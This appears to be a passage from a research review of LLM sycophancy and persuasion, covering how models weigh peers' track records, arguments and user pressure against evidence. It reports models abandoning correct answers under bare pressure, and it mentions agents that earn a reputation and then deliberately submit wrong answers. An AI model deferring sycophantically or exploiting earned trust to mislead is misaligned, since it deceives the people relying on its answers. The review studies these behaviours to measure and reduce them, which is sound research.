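The last column of the table shows how much accuracy a model can lose by following a speaker instead of a reason. Gemini 3 Flash answered 90.0% of the GPQA questions correctly by itself. With ECL it reached 97.5%, so it must have corrected at least three quarters of its mistakes. When the trusted peer was wrong, it scored 35.0%, so it gave up at least 61% of the answers it had got right alone. The same profile produced high acceptance when the peer's record was a good guide to the new question and low resistance when it was not.

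Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the trusted peer errs. Let N be accuracy with ECL when that peer is right, F accuracy with ECL when it is wrong, and B accuracy without the history. Suppose another peer has the correct answer whenever the trusted one is wrong, so that B stays the same. ECL then gives higher accuracy as long as the trusted peer's error rate is below

(N − B) / (N − F)

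For Gemini 3 Flash, this threshold is 43% on MMLU-Pro but 16% on GPQA. The assumption is less likely to hold on hard questions, where the other peers may well be wrong too. When Zhou and colleagues made all four peers wrong on GPQA and showed only their answers, explicit ECL did worse than the version without history in all three models they tested. The drop was 5 points for GPT-5-mini, 12.5 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 37.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. The implicit version did better than the explicit one in every case, which suggests that naming a single trustworthy peer encourages deference.

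Zhou and colleagues see the drop in accuracy when a trusted peer errs as evidence that the method works, since a model that ignored the profile would not be affected. That inference is sound, and it answers the worry that a model rewarded for naming a peer might state a trust that doesn't affect its answers. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) found in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* that the trust models express on a questionnaire correlates weakly, or even strongly negatively, with the trust they show in their behaviour. In ECL, the stated trust clearly does affect the answers.

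But the drop also measures what a dishonest peer could achieve by first answering a few questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying on peers who later fail or become compromised. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that behave well until they have earned a reputation and then submit wrong answers. The paper's system combines each agent's record with an assessment of its current answer, so a good record alone does not guarantee influence.

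GPT-5-mini's results give some hope that a single model can recognize a reliable peer and still resist it when it is wrong. The model named the reliable peer on 98.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions and lost only 8.9 points when that peer was wrong, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. But it also gained far less than Gemini 3 Flash when the peer was right.

### Keeping a longer record

A peer that is good at mathematics may be poor at recalling facts, and five unrelated questions will not reveal this. In Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, the record lies outside the prompt and depends on the kind of question. After each question, the system receives feedback on which peers were right. A peer's score for a new question works out as

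s = η · Σ γ^age · c · (similarity)²

The sum runs over earlier questions, with c equal to +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The similarity term compares the central model's internal representations of the old and new questions. The factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of older evidence, and η sets the scale.

Choosing the peer with the highest score, without reading any of the answers, gave about 60.7% accuracy across six benchmarks outside the training domains, compared with 59.1% for majority voting and 57.5% for the best single peer. The full method also uses the central model's judgement of the answers. It did slightly worse than choosing by score alone with the three Qwen3 models, and better by less than a point with the two stronger Qwen3.5 models, so most of its gain came from the peers' records.

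The method was less useful when the evidence conflicted. Feng and colleagues also changed which peer was reliable partway through their tests. When the change was clearest, the full method raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 71.0% to 77.0%. When half the history supported each pattern, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 66.0%, and three of the other four models also lost accuracy. The method also needs feedback on whether answers were correct, and it became less accurate when the researchers withheld more of that feedback. This seriously limits its practical use, because models that could readily check every answer would have less need to trust their peers.

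Finding the right peer also does not guarantee a better answer. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each, and only two of the passages contained evidence for the answer. Agents that remembered earlier rounds consulted peers with evidence more often, by 4.9 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and 4.1 in Gemma-4-31B. Yet the final answer scores changed by −1.3 points in Qwen and +0.2 in Gemma, and both 95% intervals include zero. In Qwen, the agents with memory more often saw an answer better than their own, but they did not adopt their peers' answers more often. The agents exchanged only short answers, which gave an agent little reason to change its mind even when it had consulted the right peer.

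## What a trained model uses to decide whether to switch

When a peer has no track record, a model can use only the peer's answer, the peer's reasons and its own knowledge. Training might teach the model to weigh those reasons, or it might teach a simpler rule that gives the same results on the training questions.

### What a sound argument should change

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds of a claim:

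odds after = odds before × P(argument | claim true) / P(argument | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the argument is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and a peer's answer 0.2, the odds of the peer's answer against its own are 0.2 to 0.6. An argument that is four times more likely if the peer's answer is true than if the model's is raises the odds to 0.8 to 0.6, so the model should switch. A bare assertion that peers make equally often whether it is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

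A peer's assertion is some evidence if the peer is usually right. Under Yang and Yeung's rule for two-option questions, a vote from a peer who is 80% reliable has the same ratio as the argument above. But an argument's ratio should depend on its content. If a peer substitutes its solution into an equation and both sides match, the ratio is very large, because a wrong solution would fail the check. If the peer cites a study that the model cannot look up, the ratio is much closer to 1, because a mistaken peer could have written the same sentence. Introducing an error into a necessary step of a good argument should lower its ratio.

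*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to measure sycophancy. It asks a model for its prior belief and for the likelihood of the evidence, calculates the updated belief these imply, and compares it with the one the model reports. This tests only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model that greatly overrated a bad argument could still pass.

### What predicted a switch after PBT

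Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked for signals that predict when Llama-3.1-8B switches after PBT. They took test dialogues in which the model's side had given one answer and the peer another, and kept those in which the model then settled on one of the two. For each dialogue they recorded six features:

- the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how widely 20 sampled answers from the untrained model varied
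- the log probability of the original answer
- the log probability of the peer's answer
- how confident the original message sounded
- how confident the peer's message sounded
- whether the peer's answer was correct

A logistic regression on these features predicted with 96.4% accuracy whether the model would switch on held-out dialogues. Using only the two answer probabilities, it was 95.9% accurate. Entropy, perceived confidence and actual correctness had no statistically significant weight. The model's resistance and acceptance were both about 60% on this test, so it probably switched in about half the dialogues, and always guessing "switch" would have been about 50% accurate.

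The researchers conclude that PBT teaches the model to compare the two answers and adopt the more likely one. The published weights are +0.36 for the original answer and −0.36 for the peer's, which fits this conclusion only if the regression predicts keeping the original answer. Because the weights are equal and opposite, the regression in effect uses the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. That ratio is the prior odds in Bayes' rule if the researchers measured the probabilities before the model saw the peer's argument, but they don't say whether they did. If the argument was already in the prompt, the probabilities include its effect and would predict the final answer however the model arrived at it.

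### Why this is not evidence of judging arguments

The regression is consistent with a model that compares how plausible the answers are. It does not show that the model checks the steps of an argument, but it could hardly have detected this because none of the six features measures an argument's quality.

The arguments also gave the model little to check. The prompts limited persuaders to one or two sentences. In 11 of the 20 conversations the researchers read between a PBT-trained 70B model and an untrained 8B model, the trained model repeated itself. In the World Cup example, the peer first argues, circularly, that if Martin Peters had not scored, the official record would not show that he had. A model that judged such arguments perfectly would set them aside and compare the answers, as the regression suggests the trained model does.

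Comparing answers works as long as the truth usually seems more plausible to the model than the alternative. But suppose the model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.5 and the truth 0.3. It will switch from the truth to the misconception as soon as a peer mentions it, and won't switch the other way however good the argument. A model that weighed arguments could switch to the truth, since an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the truth would raise its odds against the misconception from 3:5 to 6:5.

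This may be why PBT made the two small models easier to mislead on TruthfulQA but reduced the share of misconceptions the 70B model adopted from 38.5% to 27.5%. Fewer of the misconceptions were probably plausible to the 70B model.

Comparing fixed probabilities also cannot explain every switch. A model that picks its most probable option will pick the same one again if the probabilities have not changed. In PBT's test, such a comparison could still produce a switch, because the trained model had not written the answers it was defending and because a peer can answer an open question with something the model had not considered. Neither reason applies to DuET-PD, where each model picks its own first answer from a visible list. Yet untrained Llama-3.1-8B abandoned nearly all its correct answers there, so the peer's messages must have changed the probabilities it assigned to the options.

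### Repetition compared with reasons

Tan and colleagues measured how much each of DuET-PD's six appeals adds to the effect of repetition alone. The table gives the percentage of answers that models without DuET-PD training changed after three messages. The small open models have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Technique | GPT-4o models: wrong answers corrected | GPT-4o models: harmful flips | Small open models: wrong answers corrected | Small open models: harmful flips |
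|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 78.1 | 32.2 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Logic | 85.4 | 40.3 | 83.7 | 73.4 |
| Evidence | 85.8 | 40.9 | 82.7 | 74.0 |
| Authority | 84.2 | 40.2 | 83.4 | 76.0 |
| Expert | 82.0 | 38.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| Positive emotion | 79.6 | 34.1 | 79.5 | 65.8 |
| Negative emotion | 80.9 | 34.7 | 81.2 | 65.9 |

Repetition swayed the seven small models at least as much as any appeal did, and emotional appeals made wrong peers noticeably less persuasive. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, logic and evidence added 7 to 9 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that these more capable models can engage with the substance of an argument.

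The table gives only weak support for that. Appeals to authority, which need no reasoning steps, worked almost as well as logic. Evidence also added slightly more to harmful flips (8.7 points) than to corrections (7.7). The support is stronger if we count only the answers that repetition had left unchanged. Adding evidence changed about 35% of those when the peer was right and 13% when it was wrong. But a correct option may be easier to accept once something draws attention to it, whatever the quality of the evidence.

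### More text, more switching

The appeals in DuET-PD were short and written for the test. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) instead used reasoning that other models had produced while answering the same multiple-choice questions. It presented this reasoning to eight models as a challenge to their first answers, about half of which were right.

| Challenge | Harmful flips (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
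|---|---|---|
| Answer only, neutrally worded | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Reasoning with half its sentences removed | 34.3 | 51.9 |
| Full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7 | 92.9 |

Full reasoning raised corrections by about 35 points over the neutral answer, but it also raised harmful flips by 29 points. The gap between corrections and harmful flips, which measures how well the models distinguished correct challenges from incorrect ones, grew only from 15 points to 21. Reasoning with half its sentences removed still produced about 60% of the added effect. A blunt assertion with no reasons made the models switch most often, so a change of wording had more effect than a complete argument.

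Kim and Khashabi also had Gemini 2.5 Flash score 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenge scored 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning when the model switched and 2.6 points lower when it didn't. This could mean that models respond to the quality of an argument, but the scores may partly measure correctness, because a judge that has the right answer will probably give the argument for it a higher score.

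Hao and colleagues removed that ambiguity by keeping the peers' answer wrong and varying only the text that came with it. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.4% of cases when it saw only the peers' choice and in 64.8% when they asserted it. Adding general text that didn't help solve the question raised the rate to 78.2%, and adding specific but wrong reasoning raised it to 87.0%. More than half of the apparent effect of reasoning therefore appeared with text that had no bearing on the answer. The versions also differed in length, so the rest of the increase can't be attributed to content alone.

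Unsound arguments can still change a model's answer when bare assertion does not. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) kept only the cases in which a model answered the question correctly and did not accept a bare false claim. They then presented up to three arguments for that claim, all built on the same fallacy, such as equivocation (using one word in two senses). On average, Llama-3.1-405B resisted all three in 77% of these cases, compared with 60% for the 8B version. Against equivocation, the larger model did so in only 29%.

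These models were clearly responding to something in the arguments. But the arguments could also contain invented facts, so a model might have believed a false premise without considering whether the conclusion followed. The study has no sound arguments for comparison. *Who Flips?* (2026) varies the length and supposed source of arguments, but it too challenges only correct answers.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

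To find out what a model relies on, researchers would have to vary the quality of an argument independently of the answer it supports. In ordinary debates, the quality of an argument tends to vary with the answer it supports, so a model that compares answers will mostly behave like one that checks arguments.

The experiment would test all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with right or wrong answers. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A sound argument can't lead to a wrong answer, so a valid argument for a wrong answer must contain a false premise. The question could come with a short set of invented facts, so the model could check every premise against them. In each case, the model would start with a different answer from the peer's.

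| Peer's answer and argument | A model that compares plausibility | A model that checks the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid argument | Switches | Switches |
| Right answer, invalid argument | Switches | Gives the argument no weight |
| Wrong answer, valid argument with a false premise | Keeps its answer | Finds the premise and keeps its answer |
| Wrong answer, invalid argument | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |

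The second column assumes that the right answer seems more plausible to the model. Questions where it doesn't would provide a further test, because only a model that checks arguments could then accept the valid argument for the right answer.

Each valid argument should have an invalid version with the same length, tone and conclusion, but one broken step. The model should be able to spot the broken step when shown it alone, because otherwise a failure would show only that the problem was too hard. This control is especially important because Pradhan and Goley's models often overlooked a flaw in discussion that they could find in isolation. Researchers would also record the model's odds between the two answers before and after it reads the argument. The odds after divided by the odds before give the likelihood ratio that the model in effect assigned to the argument. If the valid and invalid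 versions get the same ratio, the model is not using the step that differs.

No published study appears to have run this experiment on models trained to handle both right and wrong peers. The closest design, in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), has no peers. Models were asked whether syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) were valid. One invalid example is "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines." The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises.

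When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it correctly rejected 98% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions, but only 68% of those with plausible conclusions. It recognized every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, but only 61% of those with implausible conclusions. Reasoning step by step raised the 68% to 87% and the 61% to 93%. So models can separate validity from plausibility much better when they reason first than when they answer directly, and a peer experiment should test them both ways.

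The model in PBT's regression may lack the skill to judge arguments. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B classified 70.6% of syllogisms correctly when logic and intuition agreed and 57.7% when they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%. Training a small model on peers' arguments may therefore teach it to compare answers, because comparing answers is the only part of the task it does well.

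A model that can assess an argument may still not act on its assessment. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), most models' ratings of arguments for and against a position correlated only weakly or moderately with the opinions they then gave. Results from logic puzzles are more encouraging. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of arguments in their debates, and agents that followed the highly rated ones reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, compared with usually less than 55% for agents that did not. But the researchers did not themselves vary the arguments' quality. Arguments for the right answer are more likely to be sound, so a model that merely recognized the right answer would have produced a similar pattern.

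### Training on the argument itself

Some current training makes a model less likely to examine an argument. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) includes a fine-tuning example that asks whether the Golden State Warriors are from San Francisco, where the intended answer is yes. A peer disagrees and gives a history, with dates, of the team's moves and name change. The reply that the model learns to imitate dismisses this as "strategic repetition" without addressing the dates or explaining why they don't settle the question. A model could learn from such replies to label any opposing argument as a persuasion tactic.

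*VeriSpoof* (2026), a paper in audio forensics, trains a model to decide whether a recording is genuine and to give a rationale that marks any synthetic segments. In 20% of the rationale examples, it reverses the marking and trains the model only on the decision that follows from the reversed marking. This teaches the model to base its decision on the rationale. Copying this method directly would be dangerous in a debate, where a model should follow a peer's reasoning only if it is sound. But developers could adapt it by pairing each valid argument with a copy in which one part is edited to make the argument invalid, and changing the training target to match.

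An outcome reward could also encourage a model to check arguments if the training questions are well chosen. On familiar trivia, a model can often earn the reward by recognizing the plausible answer. With newly invented facts or new logic puzzles, it has no prior knowledge of the answer. If the peers' answers and tone also gave no clue to who was right, the model could succeed only by checking their reasoning or solving the problem itself. The developer would still need problems where checking an argument is easier for the model than finding the answer, because otherwise the peers' arguments wouldn't help it.

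### When only the expressed answer changes

All these tests infer a model's decision from its next answer, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues caution that a model might only be saying it agrees with its peer. A better check would keep the discussion in the context and ask about something that depends on the disputed claim. For instance, one of PBT's test questions asks when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley. If a peer has persuaded the model that it was 1931, the model should also name Rolls-Royce as Bentley's owner in 1950. Repeating the original question in a new chat would not show whether the model was persuaded, because the argument would be gone and the model would probably return to its first answer either way.

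One of Kim and Khashabi's comparisons suggests that the concern is justified. When an opposing argument came as a reply in conversation, models abandoned 45% of their correct answers and corrected 66% of their wrong ones. Those rates fell to 31% and 56% when the models saw the same arguments side by side with their own reasoning and were asked which answer was more accurate. Since the arguments were the same, some of the switching in conversation came from how they were presented. The models may have agreed out of politeness or treated being challenged as evidence that they were wrong, but we can't tell which from their answers alone.

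## Why resisting pressure and accepting evidence are hard to separate

The PBT-trained model seems to only compare how plausible two answers are. Such a model can become firmer by switching only when the other answer is more plausible by a larger margin. This protects its correct answers but makes its mistakes harder to correct. Four studies from the second half of 2026 examine whether training and other interventions can avoid this tradeoff. In all four, a user challenges the model, and any evidence comes from a supplied note or a named source. None of them uses peer models, so applying their results to a debate is an inference.

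### Pressure after a right answer, a note after a wrong one

Ma, Zou and colleagues built a two-turn test for *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (August 2026). A model first answers a question. If the answer is right, the user names a wrong answer, gives no reason and asks whether the model is sure. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a short text that supports the correct one. The first case measures harmful flips, and the second measures acceptance. The researchers present each text in two ways, as a reference note and as the user's own opinion.

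The questions come from four datasets, TruthfulQA, PopQA, EX-FEVER and AQuA. PopQA has open questions about obscure people and places, EX-FEVER has claims to judge as true or false, and AQuA has algebra problems with five options. The notes are Wikipedia passages for TruthfulQA and PopQA, an explanation for EX-FEVER and a worked solution for AQuA.

Before training, Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 73.6% of its correct answers on average, Llama-3.1-8B 70.5%, Gemma-3-4B 49.9% and Qwen3-8B only 17.1%. Acceptance was between 54% and 64% with a reference note, and fell by 7 to 15 points in every model when the same text began with "I think".

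The researchers then trained each model with DPO on pairs that reward holding a correct answer under pressure, on pairs that reward accepting evidence, or on both together. The table shows the changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the datasets.

| Questions | Training | Harmful flips | Acceptance, reference note | Acceptance, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
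| | For evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| PopQA | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | For evidence | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure reduced its acceptance of evidence more than it increased its resistance. Adding the evidence pairs removed that loss and kept most of the gain in resistance. On PopQA, all three kinds of training improved both behaviours.

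One reason for the difference may be that EX-FEVER has only two answers. A model that switches from a wrong answer for any reason will be right, so part of its high acceptance before training (79.9%) may have come from a tendency to switch whenever someone replied. The model switched even more often under bare pressure, in 91.2% of cases. Training against pressure would suppress this tendency, which would look like reduced responsiveness to evidence. In PopQA, a model seldom reaches the right name just by changing its answer. But the number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, because the same training also lowered acceptance on AQuA, which has five options. A control that challenged wrong answers without evidence would show how much of the acceptance depended on the notes.

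### Separating a trade-off from a failed intervention

A drop in acceptance after training against pressure is a trade-off only if the training also reduces harmful flips. Ma and colleagues therefore first check whether each intervention met its own goal. Training against pressure must reduce harmful flips, and training for evidence must raise acceptance in at least one of the two presentations. They count a result as a trade-off if the intervention meets its goal but worsens the other behaviour, and as a failure if it doesn't meet its goal.

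Joint training has to meet both goals, resisting pressure and accepting evidence. The researchers call a result a trade-off if at least one of the three rates improves and at least one gets worse, so a successful result can also be a trade-off.

| Model | Pairs for holding | Pairs for accepting | Datasets with both goals met | Datasets with a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 336 | 875 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
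| Llama-3.2-3B | 233 | 986 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 399 | 926 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,006 | 786 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Seven of the 16 joint results count as trade-offs, but they vary widely in size. Gemma's trade-off is on EX-FEVER, where its acceptance fell by 0.5 points, about two questions, while its harmful flips fell by 15.4 points. The trade-off is much clearer for Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset, where its acceptance of reference notes fell by 24.3 points.

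Qwen3's three trade-offs probably reflect failed training. Its harmful flips rose by 7 to 18 points on the three datasets involved, while acceptance mostly improved. But harmful flips also rose on all four datasets when the researchers trained the model only to hold its answers, so accepting more evidence does not explain the increase. When they trained Qwen3 to imitate only the better replies from the same pairs, it met both goals on three datasets. Across all four models, imitation produced six trade-offs in 16 joint results, nearly as many as DPO.

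The training data may explain some of the failures. Ma and colleagues write only that they built the pairs from each model's behaviour before training, but they seem to have used the cases in which the model had already behaved well. The published rates imply that the four models had kept 336, 234, 399 and 1,003 correct answers under pressure, which almost exactly match the numbers of holding pairs. The numbers of accepting pairs are also within 2% of the number of mistakes each model had corrected. If this reading is right, Llama-3.1-8B never trained on the roughly 1,000 questions where it had given in, and the models that gave in most had the fewest examples of holding firm.

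### Looking for the two behaviours inside the model

The researchers next looked for the parts of each model that drive the two behaviours. They began with a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one:

m = log( P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) )

They then scored every neuron and every attention head, a unit that carries information between positions in the text:

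score = average of (activity with the user's message − activity without it) × ∂m/∂(activity)

The first factor measures how much the message changes the component, and the second measures how much a small change in the component affects the preference. If a message raises a neuron's activity by 2, and each unit of activity lowers m by 0.1, the neuron scores −0.2. The researchers ranked the components by the size of their scores, once for pressure on correct answers and once for evidence on wrong ones.

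These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by running the model without the second message but giving the top-ranked components the activity they had when the message was present. On PopQA, swapping in this activity for 5,000 components reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect on m, while doing the same for random components had almost no effect. The top-ranked components therefore matter for each behaviour, but the researchers point out that this test does not show that the two behaviours share a mechanism.

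The evidence for sharing is the overlap between the two rankings. On TruthfulQA, they had 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons in common, and 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads, depending on the model. Across all the datasets, the overlap among the top 50 neurons was 38% to 90%, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance.

The researchers also calculated the average change that each kind of message makes to the model's internal state, which gives one direction for pressure and another for evidence. The cosine between these two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all 16 combinations of model and dataset, where 1 would mean they are the same and 0 would mean they are at right angles. Pushing the model's state away from the pressure direction would therefore usually push it away from the evidence direction too.

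Both comparisons used no message as the baseline, so the overlap includes anything the model does in response to any second message. Comparing against a neutral reply instead, such as a request to answer again, would have shown how much of the overlap is specific to changing an answer.

Lee's *Room to Reconsider* (November 2026) gives another reason for caution about the cosines. Lee found a cosine of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, but withdrew the result because the same calculation gave 0.6 to 0.9 with shuffled labels. This shows that a high cosine can mean very little without a control, but it does not refute the other measurements, because Lee's directions separate answers that the model kept from answers that it changed.

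Ma and colleagues argue that models with less internal overlap improve more selectively, but their joint training results do not fit this well. Gemma had the highest overlap among the top 50 neurons on every dataset, yet it was the only model to meet both goals on all four. Qwen3 had the lowest average overlap and did worst. The cosines fit the argument better, since Qwen3's were the highest on average, but four models are too few to tell whether the argument is right.

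### Making the two directions orthogonal

If the pressure and evidence directions share a component, removing it might allow each behaviour to change separately. The researchers subtracted from each direction the part that lies along the other:

pressure⊥ = pressure − (projection of pressure onto evidence)

They did the same for evidence, then added the resulting directions to the model's internal state while it answered TruthfulQA questions. They tested 36 combinations of model, location and goal. A combination counted as selective if harmful flips did not increase and acceptance improved in both presentations. Ten were selective with the adjusted directions, compared with five with the unadjusted ones.

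This is weak evidence that the method works. The test has only 120 questions, and the smallest improvements in acceptance, 1.2 to 1.5 points depending on the model, each represent a single answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of selective combinations fell from two to one. Gemma's best result used the original directions. Harmful flips fell by 10.3 points, and acceptance rose by 6.2 and 9.9 points.

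### Models that defer less also accept less

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) extends the question to commercial models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often models adopt a user's position with how often they adopt the position of a source described as trustworthy. In half the cases, the model had first been wrong and the position was correct. In the other half, the position was incorrect. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's positions and 27% of the source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. The researchers found the same pattern in two small open-weight models.

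The researchers then tried to reduce deference within each model by adding a prompt against sycophancy. In the open-weight models, they also steered the internal state. The models adopted the user's positions less, but they also adopted the source's positions less. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones. The prompts mentioned only the user, so the models apparently applied the warning more widely than its wording required.

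These results do not prove that a model must give up one ability to gain the other. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between models could reflect confidence. A model that is surer of its answers will move less for any claim, whoever makes it. Comparing a model with itself avoids much of this problem, but they tested only interventions that were not designed to preserve acceptance. A correlation among existing models also cannot show what different training would produce. The pattern already has exceptions, such as Grok 4.6 in the tests by Jawaid and colleagues.

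The study's strongest evidence comes from disabling some of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The researchers looked for weights that supported deference to users but mattered little for ordinary question answering, and set 1,000 of them to zero, out of billions. On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to the user in 37.5% of cases, down from 57.4%. Its results on general tests and its ability to learn new labels from examples in the prompt hardly changed.

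The same change made the models less responsive to reliable sources. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the correct answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.86 instead of 6.14, a reduction of 53%. The effect of a user's wrong claim on a correct answer fell by only 35%. The balance was better in Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect of the correct source fell by 25% and the effect of the wrong user fell by 42%.

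When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the selected weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as in the original search. A search based on recalling facts shared only about 1%, so answering factual questions does not alone explain the overlap. Repeating the original search with new examples of deference gave an overlap of 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, which is what a complete match would produce. The overlap between deferring and accepting claims from reliable sources is less than half of that.

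The search protected ordinary question answering, but the researchers left acceptance of reliable sources unprotected to see whether it would suffer. Repeating the search with acceptance also protected would show whether the remaining weights alone are enough to reduce deference.

### Treating pressure and evidence as different kinds of text

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) took this more direct approach. Its method, SPAE, changes how much attention a model gives to different parts of its prompt and needs no training. The model first copies out any passages in the prompt where someone merely claims an answer, and any supplied information that bears on the question. It then answers the original prompt with less attention on the claims and more on the information.

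Suppose the selected words receive a share s of the model's attention. Multiplying their weight by λ and rescaling so that all the shares still add up to 1 gives them a new share:

s′ = λs / (1 + (λ − 1)s)

With λ = 0.3, a user's claim would drop from 20% of the attention to about 7%. For useful information, λ is above 1. Some of the tested models also have layers that store the text in a running memory, where SPAE changes how strongly each word is written.

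The researchers tested SPAE on their own benchmark, CoPE-Bench, which presents each question in six versions. In the hardest version, the user and a supplied passage support different answers, and both differ from the model's original answer. For example, one question asks when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. The model's original answer is 1995, the user says 2010, and the researchers have edited the passage to support 1987. The model must answer 1987 to be marked correct.

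SPAE reduced how often Qwen3.5-9B adopted the user's wrong answer from 24.5% to 6.0% of cases, and raised how often it followed the supplied text from 50.5% to 60.2%. The model also became slightly more accurate when the user or the text supported the right answer. Applying the same changes to randomly chosen words made it worse at separating pressure from evidence, so the improvement depended on which words were chosen.

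In a two-turn version, the claim and the text arrive after the model has answered. Selectivity is the share of cases in which the model follows the text minus the share in which it follows the user. Averaged over five models, it was 22.8 points with no intervention and 25.6 with the orthogonal steering method of Ma and colleagues. A prompt that explained the difference between unsupported claims and supplied information raised it to 44.8, so telling the models which kind of text to trust removed much of the difficulty. SPAE raised selectivity to 53.6.

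CoPE-Bench includes only questions the model first answered correctly, and it rewards the model for following a passage that the researchers made false. In ordinary use, many of the answer changes it counts as successes would be harmful. SPAE recognizes information by its role in the prompt, which is easier than judging evidence, and it would amplify a false note as readily as a true one. In a debate, peers usually give their answers and reasons in the same message, and wrong peers give reasons too. Separating claims from reasons would help a model ignore bare votes, but the model would still have to decide which reasons were sound.

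### Room to reason before answering

In Lee's study, the model gets no evidence. The user says the answer seems wrong and asks whether the model is sure. The model then writes a reply before choosing again. Lee varied the maximum length of that reply. The limits are in tokens, and the last three columns are percentages or percentage points.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Harmful flips | Mistakes corrected | Change in accuracy |
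|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9 | 27.3 | +1.2 |
| | 1,024 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |

Longer replies led to many more corrections and, in most cases, few or no extra harmful flips. A short limit on reply length can therefore make a model look both easily swayed and unable to fix its mistakes. However, the models gave their first answers without reasoning, so the second turn was their first chance to work through the question. Without a control that let them reason but did not challenge them, we can't tell how many corrections the challenge itself caused.

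Lee also tested whether correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one share an internal signal. Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state just before its reply to distinguish the wrong answers the model would keep from those it would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the predictions were better than chance in all three models tested and provided some information beyond the model's confidence in its first answer. They provided no additional information when replies were long.

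Lee concludes that a single tendency to switch governs both behaviours only when the model can't finish its reasoning. Another explanation is that the model's internal state before a long reply is a poor predictor of whether it will correct itself, in which case the classifier would have learned nothing useful to transfer. Lee does not report how well the classifier predicted the corrections themselves, which would help distinguish these explanations.

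Steering the internal state did not separate resisting pressure from accepting evidence. In Qwen3-4B, which had to answer without reasoning in this test, one setting reduced harmful flips from 6.1% to zero but also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Applying the steering only when the model's first answer was probably right improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the same method would have gained 6.9 points, so most of the possible benefit depended on knowing when the model should keep its answer.

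The other evidence for a shared mechanism also comes mainly from immediate answers. Ma and colleagues compared answer probabilities directly in their internal analysis and their steering tests, and Shapira and colleagues asked for only an option letter. It is unknown whether the overlap would matter after a full page of reasoning.

### Why balanced training did better elsewhere

Some of the disagreement with earlier work comes from what researchers count as a trade-off. Holistic DPO's success on safety questions came with a 1.4-point drop in acceptance, which would be a trade-off under the rule used by Ma and colleagues. PBT's result in Mistral-7B would also be one. In Llama-3.1-8B, which all three projects trained, joint training met both goals on three of four datasets, so the results for that model agree fairly well.

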